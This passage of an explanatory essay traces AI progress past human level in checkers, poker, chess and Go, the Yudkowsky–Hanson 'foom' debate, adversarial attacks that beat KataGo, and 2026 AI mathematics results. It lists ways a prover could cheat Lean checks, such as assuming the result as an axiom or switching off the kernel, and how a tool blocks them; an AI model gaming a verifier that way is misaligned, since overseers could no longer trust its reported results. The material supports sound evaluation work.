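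Cepheus confirmed some of what good players believed, including that the dealer has an advantage, worth between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per game. But its play differs from that of some strong players, who make the last permitted raise in the first betting round with a wide range of hands. As dealer, Cepheus almost never makes that raise, even with a pair of aces.

### Why the last improvements cost the most

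The cost of each further improvement rises steeply near an equilibrium. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, prove a limit on how much regret can remain. If a decision has n actions whose payoffs differ by at most L, then after T rounds the average regret is no more than

L × √(n / T).

Rock-paper-scissors has three actions, and payoffs differ by at most two dollars. The formula guarantees an average regret of at most one cent after 120,000 rounds, but a tenth of a cent takes 12 million. Making the guarantee ten times tighter takes a hundred times as many rounds.

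Real runs usually converge faster than the guarantee, but later gains still take more computation than earlier ones. Tammelin and colleagues tested CFR+ on random games in which each player has 1,000 options. It needed 83 passes to bring exploitability down to 0.001, 331 to reach 0.0001 and 4,836 to reach 0.000001. Per unit of exploitability removed, the last stretch took about 165 times as many passes as the one before it. The older method needed 510 passes to reach 0.001 and had not reached 0.0001 after 10,000, so a better algorithm can save an enormous amount of computation without removing this pattern.

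Similarly, the Chinook team reports in ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* that looking further ahead brought diminishing returns beyond a certain depth.

### How far above people the limit was

Both games support the claim that machines do not have to stall at human level, but neither shows a rapid rise from there to the limit in calendar time. Marion Tinsley, who lost only three games of checkers between 1950 and 1991, narrowly beat Chinook in 1992. By 1996 the program was much stronger than any person, and the proof came 11 years later. The actual delay may have been shorter, because Chinook could have been playing almost perfectly for years before the proof. In poker, the program Polaris narrowly lost to professionals in 2007 and narrowly beat them in 2008, about six years before Cepheus. But the final computation for Cepheus started with no knowledge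 of strategy and reached nearly perfect play in ten weeks.

The best human checkers players were close to the limit of the game. Tinsley and Chinook drew six games in their 1994 rematch before Tinsley withdrew because of illness. Even a flawless program can only draw against a person who makes no losing mistake.

Poker allows a finer measurement. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the original paper, reports matches between Cepheus and older programs. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per game.

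| Program | Exploitability | Actual loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

Polaris 2008 was roughly as good as the professionals it played, and it lost only 22 thousandths of a big blind per game to Cepheus, which plays near-perfectly. Professionals commonly hope to win 50 from a weaker opponent, so by that standard Polaris left modest room for a better player. An opponent designed specifically to beat Polaris could have won more than ten times as much as Cepheus did. How much an opponent can win from a player therefore depends on whether the opponent only plays perfectly or also knows that player's weaknesses.

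The evidence from human opponents is weaker. Cepheus won 170 per game from visitors to its website, most of whom never finished a 100-game match. Among the 821 who played at least 500 games, the best fifth lost 87 per game, but the researchers did not know whether any of these players were professionals.

Nobody seems to have suffered serious harm from either solution. In Live Science's *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers*, an outside researcher predicted that people would keep playing checkers, as they had kept playing chess. The obvious misuse of Cepheus is cheating at online poker. A cheater who played 200 games an hour with a $10 big blind, and won at the rate Cepheus managed against the best fifth of those visitors, would make about $170 an hour. That would hurt the other players, but it is far from severe harm.

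These methods are also useful outside games. Bowling and colleagues point out that security agencies already use game theory to schedule airport checkpoints, air marshals and coast guard patrols. As in the games, the planner wants a strategy that an opponent cannot exploit even after studying it. But the rules of checkers and poker define those games completely, while a patrol schedule is optimal only for the planner's model of attackers and targets, which may be incomplete.

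## Chess and Go, learned in hours after decades of research

The rules of chess and Go are as complete as those of checkers, but nobody has computed perfect play for either game. Chess has about 10^47 possible positions and shogi about 10^71, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), while checkers has about 5 × 10^20. Researchers can still measure how far programs have surpassed people and how long that took. For chess, it took a few hours counting only the program's training, or half a century counting the research that preceded it.

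### How the programs learned

DeepMind trained the first versions of AlphaGo to predict the moves of human experts, then improved them through self-play. One version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A stronger one, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It was given only the rules of Go and started by playing random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that expert data can limit the performance of a system that learns to copy it.

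AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move, which says how promising the move looks, and an estimate of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The search uses these numbers to look ahead:

1. From the current position, follow a line of play by repeatedly choosing the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions that the search has already reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.
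2. On reaching a position that is new to the search, run the network on it.
3. Use the resulting estimate to update Q for every move along the line.
4. After 1,600 repetitions, which take about 0.4 seconds, choose a move to play. The more often the search tried a move, the likelier the program is to choose it.

The bonus directs the search towards moves the network rates as probable, but it shrinks each time a move is tried, so a move that keeps leading to bad positions loses priority. Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 60% and a defensive move 10%. In the search, the capture leads to the loss of a larger group of stones a few moves later, so Q for the capture falls. The defensive move ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 tries, or 75%, which means the search has found a better move than the network's first choice.

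Training then adjusts the network so that it would give the quiet move something closer to 75% straight away, without any search. It also adjusts the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual result of the game. Both goals appear in the quantity that training minimises:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's result (+1 or −1) and v is the network's estimate of it. The sum is over the possible moves, where π is the probability the search gives a move and p is the probability the network gives it. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The last term penalises large values of the network's parameters, θ, so that the network doesn't merely memorise its training games.

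A better network makes the next search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) says that each round of this process improves the program only slightly. The program learned quickly because the rules of Go score every finished game automatically, which let it complete a great many rounds.

### Hours of training

Three hours into training, AlphaGo Zero greedily captured stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of which groups live or die and how to claim territory. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee in all 100 games they played under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match.

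Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, beat it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and eventually chose some previously unknown ones over them. But it was slow to learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences that people learn early.

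AlphaZero extended nearly the same method to chess and shogi. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game but kept almost all the settings the same. The table combines the AlphaGo Zero results with those from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Stockfish was a champion chess program, and Elmo was a champion shogi program.

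| Program and game | Earlier program | Time to pass it | Whole training run | Games of self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | AlphaGo Lee | 36 hours | 3 days | 4.9 million |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 9 hours | 44 million |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 million |
| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 34 hours | 21 million |

The training times reported for AlphaZero in Go changed when the work appeared in the journal *Science*. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours and that the whole run took 13 days. The chess times stayed the same.

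These times also depend on a very large amount of hardware. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, and used up to 64 newer ones to train the network. A single chip would have needed more than two years to do the work that 5,000 did in four hours. The chess program played 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play as many. The finished program needs much less hardware and plays on one machine with four TPUs.

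Stockfish was already far stronger than any person, so AlphaZero must have taken less than four hours to go from the best human level to beyond Stockfish. That is the clearest example of a fast rise past human level, measured in training time. In Go, AlphaGo Zero passed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after a day and a half of training, but further gains took longer. DeepMind trained a second AlphaGo Zero, with a larger network, for 40 days and 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, by 89 games to 11.

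### Decades of calendar time

The field of AI as a whole took about 49 years to cross the human range in chess, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a group that studies how fast AI progresses. It dates the start to 1957, when a program rated about 800 played at the level of a human beginner, and the end to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings. The highest human rating at the time was Garry Kasparov's 2851, and no person has reached 2902 since.

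Both dates are debatable, but the crossing took decades under any of the alternatives. The 1957 rating comes from a graph without a stated source, and another graph shows a machine rated above 1,000 as early as about 1950. The end date could also be 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, which would shorten the crossing to 40 years. AI Impacts prefers 2006 because winning one match does not show that Deep Blue was the better player overall.

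Chess programs improved at about the same rate below, around and above human level, and their ratings show no sign of a sudden rise when they reached it. The best program gained about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 points a year from then until July 2020, when the record was 3558. Ratings from different periods and lists are not strictly comparable.

Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from the level of human beginners to that of the best players. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs were already better than beginners by 1987, though the early evidence is poor because programs rarely played in rated tournaments. She estimates that they passed the best humans in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world.

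Programs passed through the last part of the human range much faster in Go than in chess. In chess, nine years passed between Deep Blue's victory and the first program with a higher rating than any person. In Go, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 19 months after it beat Fan Hui. Averaging progress over 30 years hides this fast final stage, which is the part that would matter to anyone waiting for a warning.

AlphaGo Zero's three days of training don't include the time people spent discovering the design improvements it used, which made a large difference. In tests with a fixed set of games, Silver and colleagues found that switching to a residual network, a type that already existed, added more than 600 rating points. Merging the two networks of earlier AlphaGo versions into one added about 600 more.

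### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of Go

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued long before AlphaGo about whether one AI system could rapidly overtake the rest of the world, a scenario nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. When DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that it was evidence for his side.

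According to Yudkowsky, Hanson had expected a system's basic design to matter less than accumulated knowledge of each subject and special components built by many companies. Needing all of these would slow any single system down. But AlphaGo Zero, built by one laboratory, discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better than its predecessors with a simpler design. Yudkowsky added that Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any self-improvement. He admitted that he would have "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains".

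The obvious objection is that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. Yudkowsky replied that people had the same closed system and still took centuries to learn it. He wrote that if the real world is different because it contains facts that are hard to learn, sceptics should state that assumption openly and watch for evidence against it.

The comparison between centuries of human play and days of training is less one-sided than it sounds. Silver and colleagues write that humankind built up its knowledge of Go from millions of games, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in three days. It may not have learned more from each game than people did collectively, and much of its advantage lay in how quickly it could play. A program loses some of that advantage when it has to wait for each result from the real world.

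Hanson replied that Go provides little evidence about how fast one system could improve across a range of tasks as wide as the economy, which was the question he and Yudkowsky had been debating. He agreed that AI often progresses rapidly in narrow areas. Computer science already had simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he regarded AlphaGo Zero's method as another. Most practical software combines many such tools in complicated ways, so he argued that discovering one more would not let its owners overtake everyone else. He thought the complexity of the human brain, and of future systems with similarly broad abilities, would be better evidence.

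Hanson had made a related argument in 2016. A small team can make a big leap in a single product, and a Go program is about as broad as an ordinary product. A whole economy advances more steadily because it averages over the work of many teams. To change his mind, someone would have to show, with data on many software projects, that AI projects produced unusually large leaps with unusually broad uses. He also estimated that, at past rates, broadly human-level AI might take centuries. That estimate looks much weaker now that a single language model can write software, translate and solve mathematical problems.

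Yudkowsky later wrote that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's view than his own view was. Systems that could generalise could be surprisingly simple, and they improved quickly when developers gave them more computing power. But he also drew the less alarming conclusion that if simple scaling can produce strong systems without self-improvement, the world might spend some time with AI that is impressive but not superintelligent.

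Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree less about single task areas than their debate suggests. Hanson accepts that a new method can produce fast gains in a narrow area, and Yudkowsky accepts that AlphaGo was not a general AI. They disagree about whether fast gains would come in many areas at once, which the results of a Go program could not settle.

Before AlphaGo had played any professional, Grace (2015) used the history of games in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* to argue that AI would cross the range of human ability slowly. Chess programs had spent about four decades beating better and better people, and backgammon programs about two. Translation and self-driving also seemed to be improving gradually. The tasks where AI crossed the human range in a few years tended to be narrow or easy, such as arithmetic. She also saw no reason to expect a combination of many slowly improving skills to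 improve much faster than its parts.

She also gave an argument against her own conclusion. Doubling the hardware had added only 30 to 60 rating points to a chess program, so hardware alone would need at least 35 doublings to lift a program from 800 to 2902. A brain might gain more from extra size. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. If the correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, seven standard deviations of size correspond to roughly two of intelligence, which she converts into about 300 chess points. At that rate, seven doublings would be enough. She calls this a very rough estimate. It also extrapolates from a modest correlation among ordinary people to brains many times larger than anyone's, so it shows at most that chess programs might be a poor guide to systems that work more like brains.

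### How far from perfect play

The Elo formula from the first section converts the gap between two ratings into an expected score, although ratings do not measure the distance to perfect play. Silver and colleagues give the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185. Ke Jie's was 3,661, according to The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught*. The gap of 1,524 points gives AlphaGo Zero an expected score of 0.99985, so Ke Jie should win about one game in 6,500. Nobody has tested that prediction, and it is risky to extrapolate so far from ratings that come from different opponents. The formula works well over a smaller gap. AlphaGo Master had a rating of 4,858, which implies that AlphaGo Zero should win 87% of their games, and it won 89%.

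If the ratings are roughly right, human Go champions were at least 1,500 points below the best possible play, because a program now plays that far above them. The ratings don't show how much further play could improve. The 40-day program was better than the three-day program, and nobody knows how much a longer run or a better method would add.

Chess is harder to judge because so many games between strong players end in draws. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times and lost 6 times, and the other 839 games were draws. With half a point for each draw, its score was 57.45%. Solving the Elo formula for the rating gap d, with E as the expected score, gives

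d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)),

so AlphaZero was only about 52 points stronger. But it won 155 of the 161 games that had a winner, or 96%. If the rules had made the players replay each drawn game until somebody won, and the odds had stayed the same, the same formula would give a gap of about 565 points. Silver and colleagues note in the *Science* paper that draws compress the rating scale in chess compared with Go and shogi.

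The problem gets worse near the limit. Most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. If so, a perfect player would score 55% against an opponent who makes a losing mistake in one game in ten and draws the rest, which is a rating gap of just 35 points. If the opponent made a losing mistake in only one game in a hundred, the gap would be between 3 and 4 points. Two programs with almost equal ratings could therefore differ tenfold in how often they make losing mistakes.

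Computers have found the best move in every chess position with seven or fewer pieces by working backwards from the end of the game, so the limit of performance is known for those positions. A game starts with 32 pieces, and AI Impacts knows of no upper bound on performance in positions with more than seven.

### Beating superhuman programs with bad Go

A program can win almost every ordinary game and still have a serious weakness. AlphaGo hinted at this when it lost the fourth game to Lee Sedol in 2016. During the match, Yudkowsky had written in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that a truly superhuman program can appear to be in an even game and then win. He later added a note conceding that the way AlphaGo lost had at least partly invalidated the post.

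Researchers later went looking for such weaknesses on purpose. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program whose code is public. They trained a second program, the adversary, whose only aim was to beat KataGo:

- The adversary played game after game against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
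- When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. It could query the network but could not see its parameters.

The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings without playing Go well. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on making AI agents more reliable, notes that amateurs easily defeat such adversaries. An amateur can thus beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats every amateur. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they place all players on a single scale.

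The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts also learned to use it unaided to beat superhuman programs consistently.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested that defence and two others. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case the original design had caused the blind spot.

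The first two defences let KataGo beat most of the attacks it had practised against, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three defences. The table gives results for the first two. Search steps measure how far the program looks ahead before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 steps.

| KataGo's defence | Adversary | Search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
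| Practice positions (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Final opponent from the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo made this mistake even though it had trained under that rule and received information about which moves the rule prohibited.

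More search made the defended programs harder to beat, and the arms race helped a little, but attacking still took much less computing power than defending. Training the gift adversary took 6% as much computing power as training the KataGo version it beat, and the last adversary in the table took less than 5%. The vision transformer reached professional strength and also lost to ring attacks, so the original network design was not the cause of the weakness.

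Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that practises only against copies of itself meets opponents with the same blind spots, so their games are unlikely to reach positions that would expose them. Self-play took AlphaZero past every human player in hours, but it may also have left gaps that an amateur would notice. This remains a hypothesis, because the experiments ruled out one alternative but did not test self-play directly.

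The previous section defined exploitability as how much a player can lose to an opponent who knows its strategy. Perfect Go play would have none. A program that loses 97% of its games to a specially trained opponent is very far from perfect play, however easily it beats people. This counts against the claim that AI reaches the limit of a task quickly, at least if the limit means an optimal solution. It is less reassuring about harm, because the attackers could practise as long as they liked against a copy that never changed, and somebody facing a dangerous system for the first time might have neither the copy nor the time. A weakness also doesn't protect people who don't know about it, and KataGo had been beating professionals for years before anyone found the ring attack.

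## Mathematics, with saturated tests and unsolved problems

A computer can check a proof as reliably as it can recognise a won game of Go, so mathematics offers the kind of feedback AlphaZero learned from. But mathematics is endless, so a system can reach the limit of a mathematics test while far more remains to be discovered. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scores of almost 98% on one set of very hard problems and 3% on another.

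### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs the FrontierMath test, whose problems expert mathematicians write and vet. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Tier 4 is the hardest part of the test.

A model can run short Python programs while it works on a problem. It then submits an answer of a specified type, such as a whole number, and a program marks it right or wrong. The model doesn't have to prove that its answer is correct, so it can score by spotting a pattern and guessing correctly.

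When Epoch launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best models solved about 5% of its problems. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 6.3%, or three of 48 problems. GPT-5 Pro later solved six, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15, or 31%, which Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes as a substantial jump. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the one problem no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

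The last score is not strictly comparable with the others because Epoch AI changed the test in June 2026. It corrected 12 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems and removed 7, which left 43. A model can lose a point for a correct answer if the problem or its answer key contains a mistake. If this had happened on all 19 faulty problems, a model that answered every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the old set.

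The corrections can account for at most half of the rise. If GPT-5.2 Pro had solved all 12 corrected problems, and none of the 15 it originally solved were among the 19 faulty ones, it would have solved 27 of the 43, or about 63%. Even compared with this unlikely best case, GPT-6 Astra scored about 35 points higher.

Another reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the old Tier 4 problems and their solutions. But GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 problems that Epoch withheld from OpenAI and only 5 of those 28, so the access does not seem to have inflated that score.

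People wrote every problem in the set and knew the answers, so a perfect score cannot show whether a system is better than the mathematicians who wrote the test. Some tests of network intrusion are also saturated.

### How a computer checks a proof

Testing a system on unsolved problems requires a way to check new proofs. Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs.

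For example, a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can start by writing the numbers as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers, because an even number is 2 times some whole number. The proof then shows that their sum is 2 times the whole number a + b. This step, 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), uses a rule of arithmetic that Lean's shared library, Mathlib, derives from the axioms. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the previous ones and rejects the whole proof if any step does not.

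The kernel checks only the statement in the file, which leaves room for cheating. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list several tricks that a system could use:

- It could prove a different theorem that merely resembles the problem.
- It could redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivially true.
- It could assume the result as an extra axiom.
- It could switch off the kernel's check.

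A tool called Comparator blocks these tricks by comparing the submission with a trusted copy of the statement and rechecking the entire proof with the kernel. Somebody still has to confirm that the trusted copy expresses the real problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes software engineers volunteering a few hours at weekends to fill in one piece of a large proof at a time. The translation can also be very long. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep result that Mathlib did not yet contain.

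### Training on verified proofs

A model can use Lean's verdicts to learn from its own attempts:

1. Developers collect many problems and use software to translate them into Lean.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem.
3. Lean checks the attempts, and the developers discard the ones it rejects.
4. The developers train the model on the proofs that passed, then let it try the remaining problems again.

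OpenAI trained an early system for olympiad problems on newly found proofs, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI's neural prover masters olympiad math problems with iterative learning*. A contributor to the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025) compared training on machine-translated problems to AlphaZero's approach to Go. He added that research groups had since begun teaching general language models to write Lean, which lets a model check each step as it goes. In July 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad using Lean, and ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver, according to Lean FRO, which develops the language.

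The comparison with AlphaZero is imperfect. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the program, which keeps the games usefully difficult, whereas developers of a theorem prover have to find problems of the right difficulty. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts yields one training example per thousand attempts, and a problem it never solves yields none. If a problem is translated into Lean incorrectly, the model also gets credit for proving the wrong statement.

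Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtained their best results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the recent progress came from this kind of training.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a catalogue of 1,217 problems posed by Erdős, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. For Epoch's newer test, FrontierMath Erdős, he chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A system solves one by proving or disproving it in Lean.

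No model could have memorised the solutions, because none existed. The test also fixes the list of problems and the budget, in response to the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes but not their failures. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and a limit of 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

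GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, which raised its total to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
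| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The extra computing power helped, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. That is over $40,000 per problem solved, compared with about $10,000 in the main test. Some of the money went on solving the same problem again, and much of it went on failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom count 172 completed attempts on 56 other problems, all unsuccessful.

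Problem 1 gives an idea of the standard. It dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different groups have the same sum, and the goal is to find how small the largest number can be. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 meet the condition, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction got it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, for any fixed fraction, there is some large enough n for which the largest number can be below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

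The score of 3% probably understates the model's mathematical ability, since a model may find a correct argument but reach the budget limit while translating it into Lean. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI published many of those solutions in a single release. That is a quarter of these hard problems in about two months, although the later solutions did not have to keep to Epoch's budget.

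### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the speed of a smooth flow can grow without bound in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased model had proved solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. In the proof, a specially designed smooth outside force stirs a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid's energy stays bounded while its top speed grows without limit. This settles two of the four official versions of the problem, both of which allow an outside force.

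According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company tried its model on all the open Millennium problems after hearing rumours that two had been solved. The agents reached the Navier–Stokes result after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate and verify it in Lean. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) adds that up to 10,000 agents worked at once and used millions of dollars of computing. They solved one of the six open problems.

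The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explains that anyone can check the theorem without trusting OpenAI, because the company published the Lean code. The only evidence for how the model found the proof is OpenAI's own account. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's software. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before its release, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's sessions helped improve its models. If that data did help, the 88-hour figure leaves out some of the human work behind the result.

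On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a stronger claim, that a fluid can break down with no outside force. When Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared, nobody outside the team had checked the claim, and the team had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by its unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI concedes that the others could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), so not all 722 can be treated as verified.

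Even a verified theorem may be less original than it looks. OpenAI announced ten results in August and said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean can't detect this because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

Mathematicians have closely examined one of the October results, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by OpenAI's model. The hypothesis concerns the Riemann zeta function, a formula whose zeros (the inputs that make it equal zero) determine how far the prime numbers stray from their expected spacing. The interesting zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and under the hypothesis they stay at least a fixed distance from its edges. Human experts had worked through the argument by 19 October, according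 to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that the proof combines many things people had "toyed with" but never put together.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The full Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all those zeros lie on a single line down the middle of the strip. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to prove it but had found a lesser result while trying. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof that he had developed with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean.

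The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file, and two independent tools confirmed that the file proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, so an error would have to get past all of them.

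Understanding the proof will take much longer. Alpöge chose the approach, but he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he warned his own summary of Claude's parts might make no sense. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

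### Why mathematics has no final score

Counting theorems would not measure progress in mathematics, because a program can print true statements such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 forever. A fixed list of important problems avoids this but covers only questions people have already asked.

Some questions on such a list may also have no answer. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove within it, provided the system is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that this could apply to some of their 68 conjectures. One candidate is the minimum number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know the number is 5, 6 or 7, but the axioms may not settle which. So nobody can be sure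 that a score of 68 out of 68 is possible.

A simple program could in principle find a proof of any provable statement by generating all possible texts in order of length and running a proof checker on each. But with 100 symbols, there are 10^2000 texts of 1,000 characters, far too many to check. The useful limit in mathematics is therefore what a system can prove with a given amount of computing power, and no one knows how to calculate it.

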